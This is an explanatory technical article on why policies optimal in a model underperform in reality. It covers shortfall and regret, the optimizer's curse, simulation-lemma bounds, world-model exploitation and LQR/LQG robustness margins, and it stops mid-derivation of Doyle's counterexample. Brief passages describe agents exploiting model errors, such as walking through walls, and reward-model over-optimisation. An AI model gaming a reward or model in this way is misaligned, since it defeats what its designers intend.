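# Why policies optimal in their own model underperform, and what robust control offers AI agents

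## Models, policies and the gap between predicted and real performance

Many automated systems choose their actions using a model, a mathematical description of how the world responds to what they do. The system or its designer searches for the course of action that scores best in the model. When the system carries it out, the real score is usually lower than the model predicted, and occasionally the system fails outright. Control engineers, who design the mechanisms that steer aircraft and regulate chemical plants, ran into this problem in the 1970s. They responded with robust control, which gives up some predicted performance in exchange for tolerance of errors in the model. People who build AI agents (programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) face much the same problem, whether the model is a physics simulator or a neural network trained to predict what happens next.

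A room with an electric heater illustrates the basic terms of control. The *state* is what one must know now to predict what comes next, here the room's temperature. The *action* is the power setting. The *model* gives the next temperature from the current temperature and the power, plus a random disturbance to account for doors opening. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "add half a unit of power for each degree below 20°C". The power affects the temperature, which in turn determines the power through the policy. This is *feedback*, which Caltech's online control textbook defines as the interaction of systems that each influence the other.

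The *value* of a policy is its total score over time. For the heater, the score might subtract points for discomfort and for electricity. Control engineers usually minimise costs and AI researchers usually maximise rewards, but a cost is a negative reward.

### Shortfall and regret

Write $V(\pi, M)$ for the value that a policy $\pi$ achieves in the true world $M$. The *nominal model*, written $\hat M$, is the single model that the designer or agent treats as its best estimate of that world, so $V(\pi, \hat M)$ is the policy's *modelled performance*. A policy is optimal in the model if no other policy has a higher $V(\pi, \hat M)$. Two quantities describe how such a policy can disappoint:

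$$\text{shortfall}(\pi) = V(\pi, \hat M) - V(\pi, M)$$

$$\text{regret}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', M) - V(\pi, M)$$

The shortfall is the gap between a policy's score in the model and its score in the real world, while regret compares two policies in the same world. Either can be large when the other is zero. Suppose a designer has two candidate policies for the heater: an eager one, which responds strongly to every degree of error, and a gentle one, which responds half as strongly. In the nominal model the eager policy scores 80 points and the gentle one 70, so the designer installs the eager policy. The table gives invented scores for three ways the real room might differ from the model.

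| | Eager policy | Gentle policy | Shortfall of eager policy | Regret of eager policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 80 | 70 | | |
| Doors open more often than modelled | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Afternoon sun, absent from the model, warms the room | 79 | 95 | 1 | 16 |
| Heater is much stronger than modelled | 20 | 65 | 60 | 45 |

When the doors opened more often, the designer's decision was right even though the prediction was badly wrong. With the afternoon sun, the prediction was nearly perfect, but the decision was 16 points worse than the best one, and nothing in the heater's record would reveal the loss. The strong heater is the only case in which the result falls short of both the prediction and what the best decision would have achieved.

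There is a simple relation between the two quantities. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that is optimal in the model and $\pi^\star$ the policy that is best in the true world. Then

$$\text{regret}(\hat\pi) = \big[\text{shortfall}(\hat\pi) - \text{shortfall}(\pi^\star)\big] - \big[V(\hat\pi, \hat M) - V(\pi^\star, \hat M)\big].$$

In the strong-heater row, the shortfalls are 60 and 5, a difference of 55. The eager policy led by 10 in the model, so the regret is 45. Model error therefore harms the decision when the model overestimates the chosen policy's score more than the best policy's, by a margin larger than the chosen policy's lead. An error that lowers every policy's score equally doesn't affect the choice.

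The two also differ in how easily anyone can measure them. A designer who runs the policy for long enough learns its real value, and so its shortfall. Regret requires the value of the best possible policy in the true world, which is generally unknown. Theorists can still bound it, under various names: it is the "planning loss" in *POMRL* (2022), a paper on planning with learned models, and the "sub-optimality gap" for Mania, Tu and Recht, in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019). (In work on systems that learn as they go, "regret" often means the excess cost added up over the whole learning period. Here it belongs to a single fixed policy.)

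### The standard problems

Much of what engineers know about model error comes from a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR) covers systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and whose cost is quadratic, so that a deviation twice as large costs four times as much. With $x_t$ for the state at time $t$, $u_t$ for the action and $w_t$ for random noise, the task is to

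$$\text{minimise the long-run average of } x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t, \quad \text{where } x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t.$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are the model. $Q$ sets the penalty for deviations and $R$ the penalty for effort. The best policy is $u_t = K x_t$, which makes the action proportional to the state. Solving the standard Riccati equation with $A$, $B$, $Q$ and $R$ gives $K$.

LQR assumes that the controller sees the whole state. Usually it sees only noisy measurements $y_t = C x_t + v_t$, where $v_t$ is measurement noise, and must estimate the state from them. The *Kalman filter* does this by predicting the next state with the model and then correcting the prediction in proportion to how far the latest measurement missed:

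$$\hat x_{t+1} = A \hat x_t + B u_t + L\,(y_t - C \hat x_t).$$

The matrix $L$ sets how strongly each measurement pulls on the estimate. The *linear quadratic Gaussian* problem (LQG) joins the two tasks, with bell-curve noise in both the dynamics and the measurements. Its solution feeds the filter's estimate into the LQR rule:

$$u_t = K \hat x_t.$$

The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller is the best possible policy if its model is exactly right, but John Doyle showed with a counterexample in 1978 that it has no guaranteed tolerance of model error.

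AI researchers generally start from a looser framework, the *Markov decision process*. The states and actions can be anything, from positions on a game board to the contents of a computer screen. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the process by six ingredients: the states, the actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on the earlier history. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward,

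$$V(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward 14 steps away counts for about half as much as one received now. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) interprets discounting as a chance of $1-\gamma$ at every step that the agent drops permanently into a "death" state without reward. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent would last 20 steps on average. Tedrake shows in his MIT course notes, *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation* (2024), that when noise never stops, the undiscounted total cost of LQR is infinite whatever the controller does. Designers therefore compare discounted totals or averages per step.

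### Certainty equivalence

*Certainty equivalence* means choosing the policy that is optimal for the estimated model, as if the estimate were exact. Mania and colleagues describe the usual procedure as observing the system, fitting a model to the observations, and designing the policy for the fitted model while disregarding the modelling error. Engineers call the result the nominal controller. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (2026) applies the same idea to the state, with a policy that acts as if its state estimate were free of error.

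The name comes from a narrower theorem. Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957 proved that in linear-quadratic problems, random shocks do not change the best decision rule. One can solve the problem as though the future were known, then substitute the best forecasts for the unknown values. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, an online economics lecture, checks this on a one-dimensional example whose numbers suit the heater. Suppose the room, left alone, keeps 90% of any deviation from its set temperature from one hour to the next, and one extra unit of power warms it by one degree. The objective penalizes deviations and extra power equally, and the discount factor is 0.95. The best policy is then to add about 0.525 units of power for each degree the room is too cold, whatever the size of the shocks.

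The size of the shocks does change the value. Starting from the set temperature, the expected discounted cost is about 28 if a typical shock is one degree, and about 112 if it is two. If the designer assumes one degree but a typical shock is actually two, the shortfall is 84 and the regret is exactly zero, as with the doors in the table.

But Simon and Theil assumed that the decision maker knows the dynamics. Suppose the real heater is four times as strong as in the model. A room one degree too cold receives 0.525 units of power, which now warm it by 2.1 degrees. An hour later it is 1.2 degrees too warm, an hour after that it is 1.44 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. The same policy works well even when the model is badly wrong about the insulation. In a room so well insulated that a deviation would never fade by itself, the policy still removes more than half of any deviation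 each hour.

Feedback hides some model errors and magnifies others, so the size of an error is a poor predictor of the harm it does. In *Reticulating Splines*, a post from his graduate course on feedback, Recht (2026) notes that two systems that behave almost identically can perform completely differently once a controller closes the loop, while very different systems can come to look the same. "Your model needs to be perfect in exactly the right places," Recht writes, adding that it is usually impossible to know those places in advance.

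### Choosing a policy that the model ranks second

A certainty equivalent agent always chooses the policy that scores highest in its model. Someone who suspects that the heater is stronger than modelled might prefer the gentle policy, even though it scores 10 points lower if the model is right. When, if ever, should an agent knowingly choose a policy that scores second-best in its own model?

One answer is that the question is badly posed, because an agent with doubts about its model should include them in the model. Suppose the agent gives probability $p$ to the strong heater and the rest to the nominal model. The eager policy then has an expected score of $80 - 60p$ and the gentle one $70 - 5p$, so the gentle policy is better once $p$ exceeds about 18%. The agent still picks the policy with the highest expected score, but it calculates that score from everything it believes rather than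 from one best estimate.

That is sound in principle, but few agents can do it. Recht argues in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026) that most realistic problems cannot be solved exactly, because once the agent must also reason about uncertain measurements, the optimisation is PSPACE-complete at best and undecidable at worst. PSPACE-complete means that every known exact method can take impractically long on large problems. The agent may also lack the probabilities it needs. Tedrake observes that it can be more practical to promise that a drone will not crash while gusts stay below 35 miles per hour than to specify how likely each gust is. The drawback of designing for the worst case is *conservatism*, the deliberate sacrifice of modelled performance to reduce loss from model error. Conservatism can mean doing more, as when a heater runs harder because it must keep pipes from freezing even on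 an unexpectedly cold night.

Planning as if the estimated model were correct, known as certainty equivalence, is easier to defend than the runaway heater suggests. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) includes a theorem that bounds the loss from planning with a wrong model in terms of the model's error, and they call certainty equivalence a powerful tool for that reason. For LQR, Mania and colleagues proved that certainty equivalence has a better performance guarantee than an earlier robust method once the estimate is close enough to the truth. However, it needs a considerably more accurate estimate than the robust method does before anyone can guarantee that it keeps the system stable.

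There is also direct evidence that a model's optimal policy can be the wrong choice. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports experiments in which agents planned in a learned model with a smaller discount factor than the one used to score them. The resulting short-sighted policies would generally score below the optimal policy if evaluated in the model with the larger discount factor. Yet intermediate discount factors did best in the real environment, and the best setting rose as the model learned from more data. A smaller discount factor shortens the planning horizon, which gives errors in the learned dynamics less time to accumulate. Whether an agent should use its model's optimal policy therefore seems to depend on how good the model is, and an agent with little data has more reason to choose a different one.

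### Control theory in AI alignment

AI and control theory already share a foundation, since reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) is a form of optimal control. Perrier's position paper *Out of Control* (June 2025) is the most explicit proposal to apply the rest of control theory to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Perrier argues that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, without the formal guarantees that would let results generalise. Perrier also argues that the field lacks a common scheme for describing where in an AI system each safeguard acts and how the safeguards affect one another.

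To address the second gap, Perrier proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from hardware through training and model behaviour up to governance. To address the first gap, Perrier wants researchers to describe these layers with the tools of control theory, including robust control. Perrier argues that these tools were made for uncertain systems and that even an approximate model can yield useful bounds, in response to the objection that a language model with billions of parameters is too complex and nonlinear for them.

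Whether a guarantee of optimality applies to the real system depends on how the method accounts for the approximation. Perrier's worked example treats a network's weights as the state, training updates as the action, and a safety score as a noisy linear measurement of the weights. Perrier solves this as a linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem and notes that the solution is provably optimal. That proof applies only to the linear model, because a real network's safety score is not a linear function of its weights. The proof does not bound the shortfall or regret that results from assuming it is.

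## Measuring the shortfall that optimisation creates

A model can be right on average about every policy and still overestimate the one that its user picks. Suppose a designer scores ten policies, and each score is as likely to be too high as too low. A policy whose score is too high is more likely to come first than an equally good policy whose score is too low, so picking the top score selects partly for quality and partly for error. With unbiased estimates, the expected disappointment is zero for any option that the analyst fixes beforehand (Ben-Haim, 2020, *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*), so the bias comes entirely from using the estimates to choose.

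### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. In their simplest example, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options all have a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, then chooses the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, and since the option is worth zero, the expected shortfall is also 0.85.

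The shortfall grows slowly with the number of options. It is about 1.5 standard deviations of the error with ten options, 2.5 with 100 and 3.2 with 1,000. These figures assume independent errors, but policies scored in the same model share many of its errors, which move all the scores together. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the expected shortfall is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. However, a planner may compare millions of candidates, which would make the shortfall larger.

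When the options differ in true value, the best one often wins on merit and the shortfall is smaller. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these figures for three options with evenly spaced true values:

| Spacing between true values | Expected shortfall | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
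| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

(The 2006 paper printed much lower shortfalls, such as 0.22 for a spacing of 1, because of a mistake in the simulation.)

Regret, unlike the shortfall, rises and then falls as the spacing grows. With a spacing of zero, the options are equally good, so the regret is zero even though the shortfall is at its largest. With a spacing of 1, the analyst chooses wrongly 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, for an expected regret of at least 0.27. With a spacing of 3, mistakes are so rare that the expected regret is only about 0.06. A large shortfall may therefore just mean that the analyst had many similar options to choose from.

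The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*. He describes the curse as an overly optimistic estimate, and says the decision need not be bad. In his example, a decision tree, chance determines which of several situations arises, and the decision maker then takes whichever of two actions has the higher estimated value. Averaging the winning estimates over all the situations overstates the value of the whole tree. An agent that plans ahead does something similar at every future decision point, so its estimate for the present can combine overestimates from many later choices.

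### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* also presents, is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a probability distribution for how good options of this kind tend to be. The result is a *posterior mean*, and the analyst ranks the options by it. If the prior is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and the estimate $x$ has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

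$$\text{posterior mean} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(x-m).$$

The noisier an estimate is, the more it shrinks towards the prior mean. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. One option has an estimate of 10 with an error standard deviation of 5, so its posterior mean is 5. Another has an estimate of 8 with an error standard deviation of 1, so its posterior mean is 7.7. An agent should choose the second option, even though its model ranks that option lower on the raw estimates. This choice requires no risk aversion, because the second option has the higher expected value once the prior is taken into account.

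The correction changes the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others or the options have different priors. If all the options share one prior and all the estimates are equally noisy, every estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards that prior's mean, so the ranking stays the same and the analyst gains only a better prediction.

The size of the correction depends on the prior. For the three worthless options, a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 shrinks each estimate by only 4%, so the expected shortfall drops from 0.85 to 0.81. An analyst who expects true values to vary that widely has little reason to doubt an estimate of 1 or 2. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's paper, notes that too wide a prior generally leaves some of the bias in place.

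With the right prior, no further correction for selection is necessary. A Bayesian who picks the best-looking of many treatments reports the same estimate for it as if nobody had tested the others, a result that Senn (2008) discusses and many statisticians find paradoxical. But this holds only if the analysis includes all the relevant data. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) gives an example from online experiments. A company that tests a change once and launches it if the result is good enough can use the ordinary posterior mean, but if it tests the same change several times and keeps only the successful experiments, it must adjust for having discarded the rest. The same kind of adjustment is necessary when someone reruns an agent's evaluation until the score looks good and discards the earlier runs.

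### Errors that accumulate over many steps

When an agent acts repeatedly, the error in a policy's estimated value comes from many small errors in predicting the next state. The *simulation lemma*, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the total error. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly. Let $\delta$ be the largest *total variation distance*, over all states and actions, between the predicted and true distributions over next states. This distance is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

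Now fix a policy, and write $V(s)$ for its true value starting from state $s$ and $\hat V(s)$ for its value in the model. Each equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\hat V(s) - V(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[\hat P(s'|s) - P(s'|s)\big]\hat V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s)\big[\hat V(s') - V(s')\big],$$

where $\hat P$ and $P$ are the predicted and true probabilities of the next state under the policy. The sum with $\hat P - P$ is the effect of one step's misplaced probability. No state is worth less than 0 or more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so moving $\delta$ of probability changes that sum by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The other sum averages the same kind of value error one step later, so it cannot exceed the largest value error anywhere, $D$. Hence

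$$D \le \frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the bound is 9.9 on a scale that runs to 100. If a model misplaces a thousandth of the probability at each step, its estimate of a policy's value can be off by about a tenth of the full scale. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same model error gives a bound of only 0.09 on a scale that runs to 10, which is less than 1%. The bound is looser over long horizons because an early mistake affects everything after it.

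Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the smallest bound that always holds. When the model has the rewards right, it is

$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

Lobel and Parr's bound comes to 9.0 in the example. The worst case is equivalent to a machine that earns 1 at every step until it breaks for good. In the model it never breaks, but in reality it has a 0.1% chance of breaking at each step. The model therefore values it at 100, but its true value is 91. The older bound is looser because it counts trajectories that have already diverged from the model as if they could diverge again. With $\delta = 0.02$, it permits an error of 198 on the 100-point scale, while Lobel and Parr's bound permits 66.

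Both bounds are hard to use on a learned model because $\delta$ is the error at the worst state and action, while training usually reduces the average error on recorded data. A model can predict almost every recorded transition correctly and still be completely wrong about an action absent from the data. Then $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bounds rule out almost nothing. Optimisation makes this worse because the planner is more likely to choose an untried action if the model overestimates its value.

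### From value error to regret

A bound on value error also limits regret. The previous section expressed regret as a difference in shortfalls minus the chosen policy's lead in the model. That lead is never negative, so dropping it gives

$$\text{regret}(\hat\pi) \le \underbrace{V(\pi^\star, M) - V(\pi^\star, \hat M)}_{\text{underestimate of the best policy}} + \underbrace{V(\hat\pi, \hat M) - V(\hat\pi, M)}_{\text{overestimate of the chosen policy}}.$$

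Neither part can exceed the largest value error, so the regret is at most twice that error, as Lobel and Parr note. In the example, this limit is 19.8 by the standard bound and 18.0 by the tight one.

The shortfall of the chosen policy is the amount by which the model overestimated it, so measuring the shortfall doesn't reveal how much the model underestimated the best policy. In the room with unmodelled afternoon sun, the model overestimated the eager heater policy, which was chosen, by 1 point and underestimated the gentle policy, which was best, by 25. Testing the eager policy would have revealed only the 1-point error.

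### When a model ranks policies in the wrong order

A value error is harmless if it leaves the ranking of policies intact. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines model exploitation by rankings alone. (A *world model* is a learned model of how an environment responds to actions.) Two models are exploitable, for a given task and set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

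$$V(\pi, \hat M) > V(\pi', \hat M) \quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi', M) > V(\pi, M).$$

By this definition, the sunny room is exploitable, though the eager policy's shortfall there is only 1 point, and the room with busier doors is not, though the shortfall there is 30. Most researchers use the term more narrowly, for a policy that scores well in a model by exploiting the model's errors. For example, an agent in a simulated maze might take a short cut through a wall because the model has not learned that the wall is solid.

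The main theorem applies when the set of policies contains an *open set*, a region in which one can adjust the probability of every action slightly in any direction. Any two models are then exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value varies smoothly with the action probabilities. If some small adjustment raises the value in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after it are a reversed pair. If no such adjustment exists anywhere in the region, one of the theorem's two exceptions must hold.

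The problem remains even if the agent is restricted to good policies. The theorem also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the optimum, and for almost deterministic policies. The same argument covers errors in the reward function, which lead to over-optimisation of reward models.

The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title. It shows that if two rankings differ, they must reverse at least one pair of policies and cannot differ only in ties. It does not show that the reversed pair includes the policy the agent would choose, or that the reversal is large enough to matter. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and an agent that sees the full state. It does not apply when a designer compares a short list of policies, because a finite list contains no open set. An inaccurate model may well rank two heater policies correctly. The paper leaves open what would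 guarantee a correct ranking for finite lists in general.

To deal with size, the paper calls two models $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some pair of policies is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both models. Using Lobel and Parr's bound, it shows that this cannot happen if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most $H$, which the paper calls the safe horizon. $H$ is the positive number that solves

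$$(H-1)(H-\varepsilon) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

A rougher rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. If $\delta = 0.001$ and the designer can accept reversals of up to $\varepsilon = 1$ unit of reward, the safe horizon is about 32 steps. Planning over 100 steps with the same tolerance requires a model about ten times as accurate.

$\delta$ alone cannot guarantee a horizon longer than $H$, but particular models can do much better than the guarantee. In a three-state example with values between 0 and 10, the paper compares models along a single line of policies, from always taking one action to always taking the other. One pair of models with $\delta = 0.81$ had a largest reversal of 0.66, against a guarantee of 8.79. Another pair with $\delta = 0.64$ had a largest reversal of 4.35, against a guarantee of 8.52. The more accurate model had a much larger reversal in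 its ranking of policies, so a designer needs to know where the errors lie as well as how large they are.

### Repairing the model where it is uncertain

In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) try to find and fix the errors in a model that a planner could exploit. They reason that people can often recognise an impossible event without knowing how to do the task. A judge sees two imagined transitions and picks the more realistic one, and training then makes the model more likely to predict that transition. The judge has to choose by realism because one who chose the more successful trajectory might prefer an agent that walks through a wall and arrives sooner.

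Random comparisons would waste most of the judge's effort on situations the model already predicts well. RENEW therefore trains several copies of the model and chooses comparisons mainly from situations where the copies' predictions differ. After each round of training, it recalculates these differences and chooses new comparisons.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested this on small maze models that had each learned from 500 recorded transitions. In a 10×10 maze, 1,600 comparisons chosen by RENEW raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, while comparisons from randomly chosen situations raised it to 93.2%. The advantage was smaller in a 20×20 maze, where RENEW reached 94.9% and random comparisons reached 93.2%. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, while random comparisons made it worse.

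However, a program with access to the true dynamics supplied all the judgements, and human judges would make mistakes. Comparisons also carry little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million of them to match or beat one trained on 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions. The main results are for prediction accuracy, and better accuracy does not necessarily mean a smaller shortfall. If the model of a maze with fixed rules still has one hole in a wall, $\delta$ equals 1, and if the hole lies on an apparent short cut, the planner will use it. Disagreement between copies of the model will not reveal an error that all the copies share.

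### Short horizons and replanning

Some agents show little shortfall without any repair. In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) study *model predictive control*, in which an agent plans a short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, observes the result and plans again. Their agent takes a few action sequences from a learned policy and improves each one using a learned model. For a version that planned 15 steps ahead, they compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the agent must swing a two-link pendulum upright. The differences were quite small across three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the short horizon limited how much errors could build up, and that replanning from the observed state corrected some of them.

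This small gap is evidence that exploitation need not be severe in practice, and it is compatible with a theorem that guarantees only that some pair of policies is ranked in reverse. The evidence comes from a single task, though, and the agent did not perform well on it. With camera images as input, the version of Dream-MPC with the small gap averaged 147 points out of 1,000, while another version, built on a different learning method, averaged 288. Scores varied widely between runs, but the comparison suggests that the first version had substantial regret even though it predicted its own return accurately.

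Spieler and Behnke also found that planning further ahead, or optimising for more iterations, sometimes lowered real performance. They suspect that the model was inaccurate beyond the horizon on which they had trained it. But an agent with a short horizon needs a separate estimate of the value of everything that happens afterwards. On Dog Run, a task with a simulated dog and 38 action dimensions, a related agent's value estimates were too high early in training and too low by the end. Disagreement among several value estimates was a useful warning sign on this task, because episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.80 when Dream-MPC did the planning.

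### A procedure for measuring the shortfall

The bounds are usually too loose to predict a particular agent's shortfall, so a designer has to measure it. This requires some access to the real system, or at least to a simulator more faithful than the planning model. A reasonable procedure is as follows.

1. **Record the prediction first.** Fix the policy, the starting conditions, the discount factor and the length of a test, and write down the value that the model predicts. With a discount factor of 0.99, a test of 500 steps captures more than 99% of the total weight on future rewards.

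2. **Check the policy on data that played no part in choosing it.** Before planning, set aside some of the recorded data and fit a second model to it. If the policy scores much lower there, the original score probably owed a lot to chance errors in the data. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* recommends the same split for simple choices: use one estimate to choose an option and an independent one to value it. This check is cheap, but it misses any error that both models share, such as an unmodelled sunny window.

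3. **Run the policy and average the difference.** Subtract the average real return from the predicted one and report the uncertainty. If returns typically vary by 20 points from one episode to the next, measuring the shortfall to within 5 points takes about 60 episodes. Sixty episodes without a failure still leave room for a failure rate of nearly 5%, so rare disasters need separate tests.

4. **Run some policies that the optimiser did not choose.** Include a simple existing policy and a few that scored slightly below the winner. If all of them fall short by the same amount, the model is too optimistic in general and the choice may be sound. If the winner falls short by much more, optimisation has probably selected for error. Any alternative that beats the winner in reality also gives a lower limit on its regret, which no test of the winner alone can provide.

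5. **Vary the amount of optimisation.** Repeat the comparison with shorter and longer horizons, and with less and more search. If the predicted value keeps rising while the real value levels off or falls, the extra optimisation is exploiting the model.

6. **Find where the predictions fail.** Compare predicted and observed next states along the paths that the policy actually takes, paying particular attention to places where separately trained models disagree. This tells the designer which data to collect next.

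7. **Keep a final set of tests for the policy that will be deployed.** A designer who tests ten similar policies and keeps the best result brings the optimizer's curse back. If each average has a standard error of 2.5 points, the best of ten will look nearly 4 points better than it is. Only fresh episodes can give an unbiased figure, and a later acceptance test should use its own as well.

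## Checking how much model error the optimal controller tolerates

Measuring a shortfall requires access to the real system, or to something close to it. But a designer can calculate from the model alone how far the real system could differ from it before the policy fails completely. When there is feedback, a difference of less than a tenth of a percent can be enough, even for a policy that is exactly optimal in the model.

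Control engineers describe this tolerance with two margins. The *gain margin* is how far the real strength of a control action can differ from its modelled strength before the system becomes unstable, meaning that deviations grow instead of dying out. For example, the heater policy that adds 0.525 units of power per degree keeps the room stable as long as the real heater is less than about 3.6 times as strong as modelled. The *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can tolerate before becoming unstable, expressed as an angle, where 360° is a delay of one full oscillation. *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs* (Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans, 1980) quotes military specifications that require both margins in piloted aircraft to protect against modelling errors, changes in the environment, manufacturing differences, wear and maintenance mistakes.

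### The guaranteed margins of LQR

According to a short history by Safonov and Fan (1997), optimal control was in trouble by 1975. In one classified study, an LQG controller made a Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A study of the F-8C Crusader aircraft also had disappointing results. Michael Athans of MIT, a leading advocate of LQG, wanted to find out what was wrong.

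The early results were reassuring. Athans's student P. K. Wong proved in 1975 that LQR, in which the controller sees the whole state, stays stable as long as its actions are more than half as strong as modelled, with no upper limit. Safonov and Athans showed in 1976 that it also tolerates a phase shift of up to 60° in every control channel.

To see where these numbers come from, imagine cutting the loop at the actuator, feeding in a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ and recording the wave that comes back. The *loop gain* $\ell(\omega)$ is a complex number that gives the relative size and phase of the returning wave, with the sign reversed. If $\ell(\omega) = -1$, the wave returns exactly as it left and keeps itself going forever, which puts the system on the edge of instability. Every LQR controller satisfies

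$$|1 + \ell(\omega)| \ge 1 \quad \text{at every frequency},$$

so $\ell(\omega)$ never comes closer than 1 to the critical point $-1$. If the actuator is $m$ times as strong as modelled, the loop gain becomes $m\,\ell(\omega)$, which equals $-1$ only where $\ell(\omega) = -1/m$. But for any $m$ above ½, the point $-1/m$ lies less than 1 away from $-1$, where $\ell(\omega)$ never goes. Extra lag rotates $\ell(\omega)$ around zero without changing its size, so it can reach $-1$ only from a point at distance 1 from zero. Every such point outside the forbidden disc is at least 60° away.

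The LQR objective has no term for model error, yet the optimal policy has this tolerance for every system. Engineers understandably took this as a sign that optimal controllers are robust, and they still rely on the tolerance. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) notes that the LQR margins hold at every flight condition that a production design covers. An alternative method had equally large margins on the paper's example, but no guarantee that they would hold elsewhere.

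A designer can get even more tolerance for model error by raising the controller's gain above the optimal value, so the more conservative controller here is the one that acts more forcefully. MIT's lecture *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) shows that tripling the LQR gain guarantees a phase margin of about 80°.

The guarantee only covers controllers that act continuously. The heater changes its power once an hour, so a heater four times as strong as modelled could destabilise the room. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives an LQR example that acts in discrete steps and tolerates a gain increase of less than $2\sqrt{R}$ when the penalty on effort, $R$, is small. With $R = 0.0001$, an actuator 2% stronger than modelled destabilises it. Lehtomaki and colleagues report that some choices of the matrix $R$ make the margins vanishingly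 small even in continuous time. *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback* (2026) reports that the usual margins also don't carry over when the controller must keep the state within safe limits. In practice, the guarantee's most important condition is that the controller sees the whole state.

### Doyle's counterexample

In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, asked what margins LQG guarantees. The whole abstract of his paper reads "There are none." His example has two states, one action and one sensor:

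$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v,$$

where a dot means the rate of change. Without control, any deviation grows. The action $u$ pushes $x_2$, which in turn pushes $x_1$, and the sensor measures only $x_1$. The disturbance $w$ has intensity $\sigma$ and strikes both states equally, and the measurement noise $v$ has intensity 1. The cost per unit of time is $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$, so a larger $q$ demands tighter control.

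The optimal controller is $u = -f(\hat x_1 + \hat x_2)$. Its Kalman filter corrects both estimates by $d$ times the latest prediction error, $y - \hat x_1$. The two gains are

$$f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma}.$$

Now suppose that the real actuator is $m$ times as strong as modelled, while the filter still uses the modelled strength. The two states and two estimates form a system of four linear equations, which is stable only if every coefficient of its characteristic polynomial is positive. Two of the coefficients depend on $m$, and they give the conditions

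$$d + f - 4 + 2(m-1)\,df > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + (1-m)\,df > 0.$$

Solving for $m$ gives

$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

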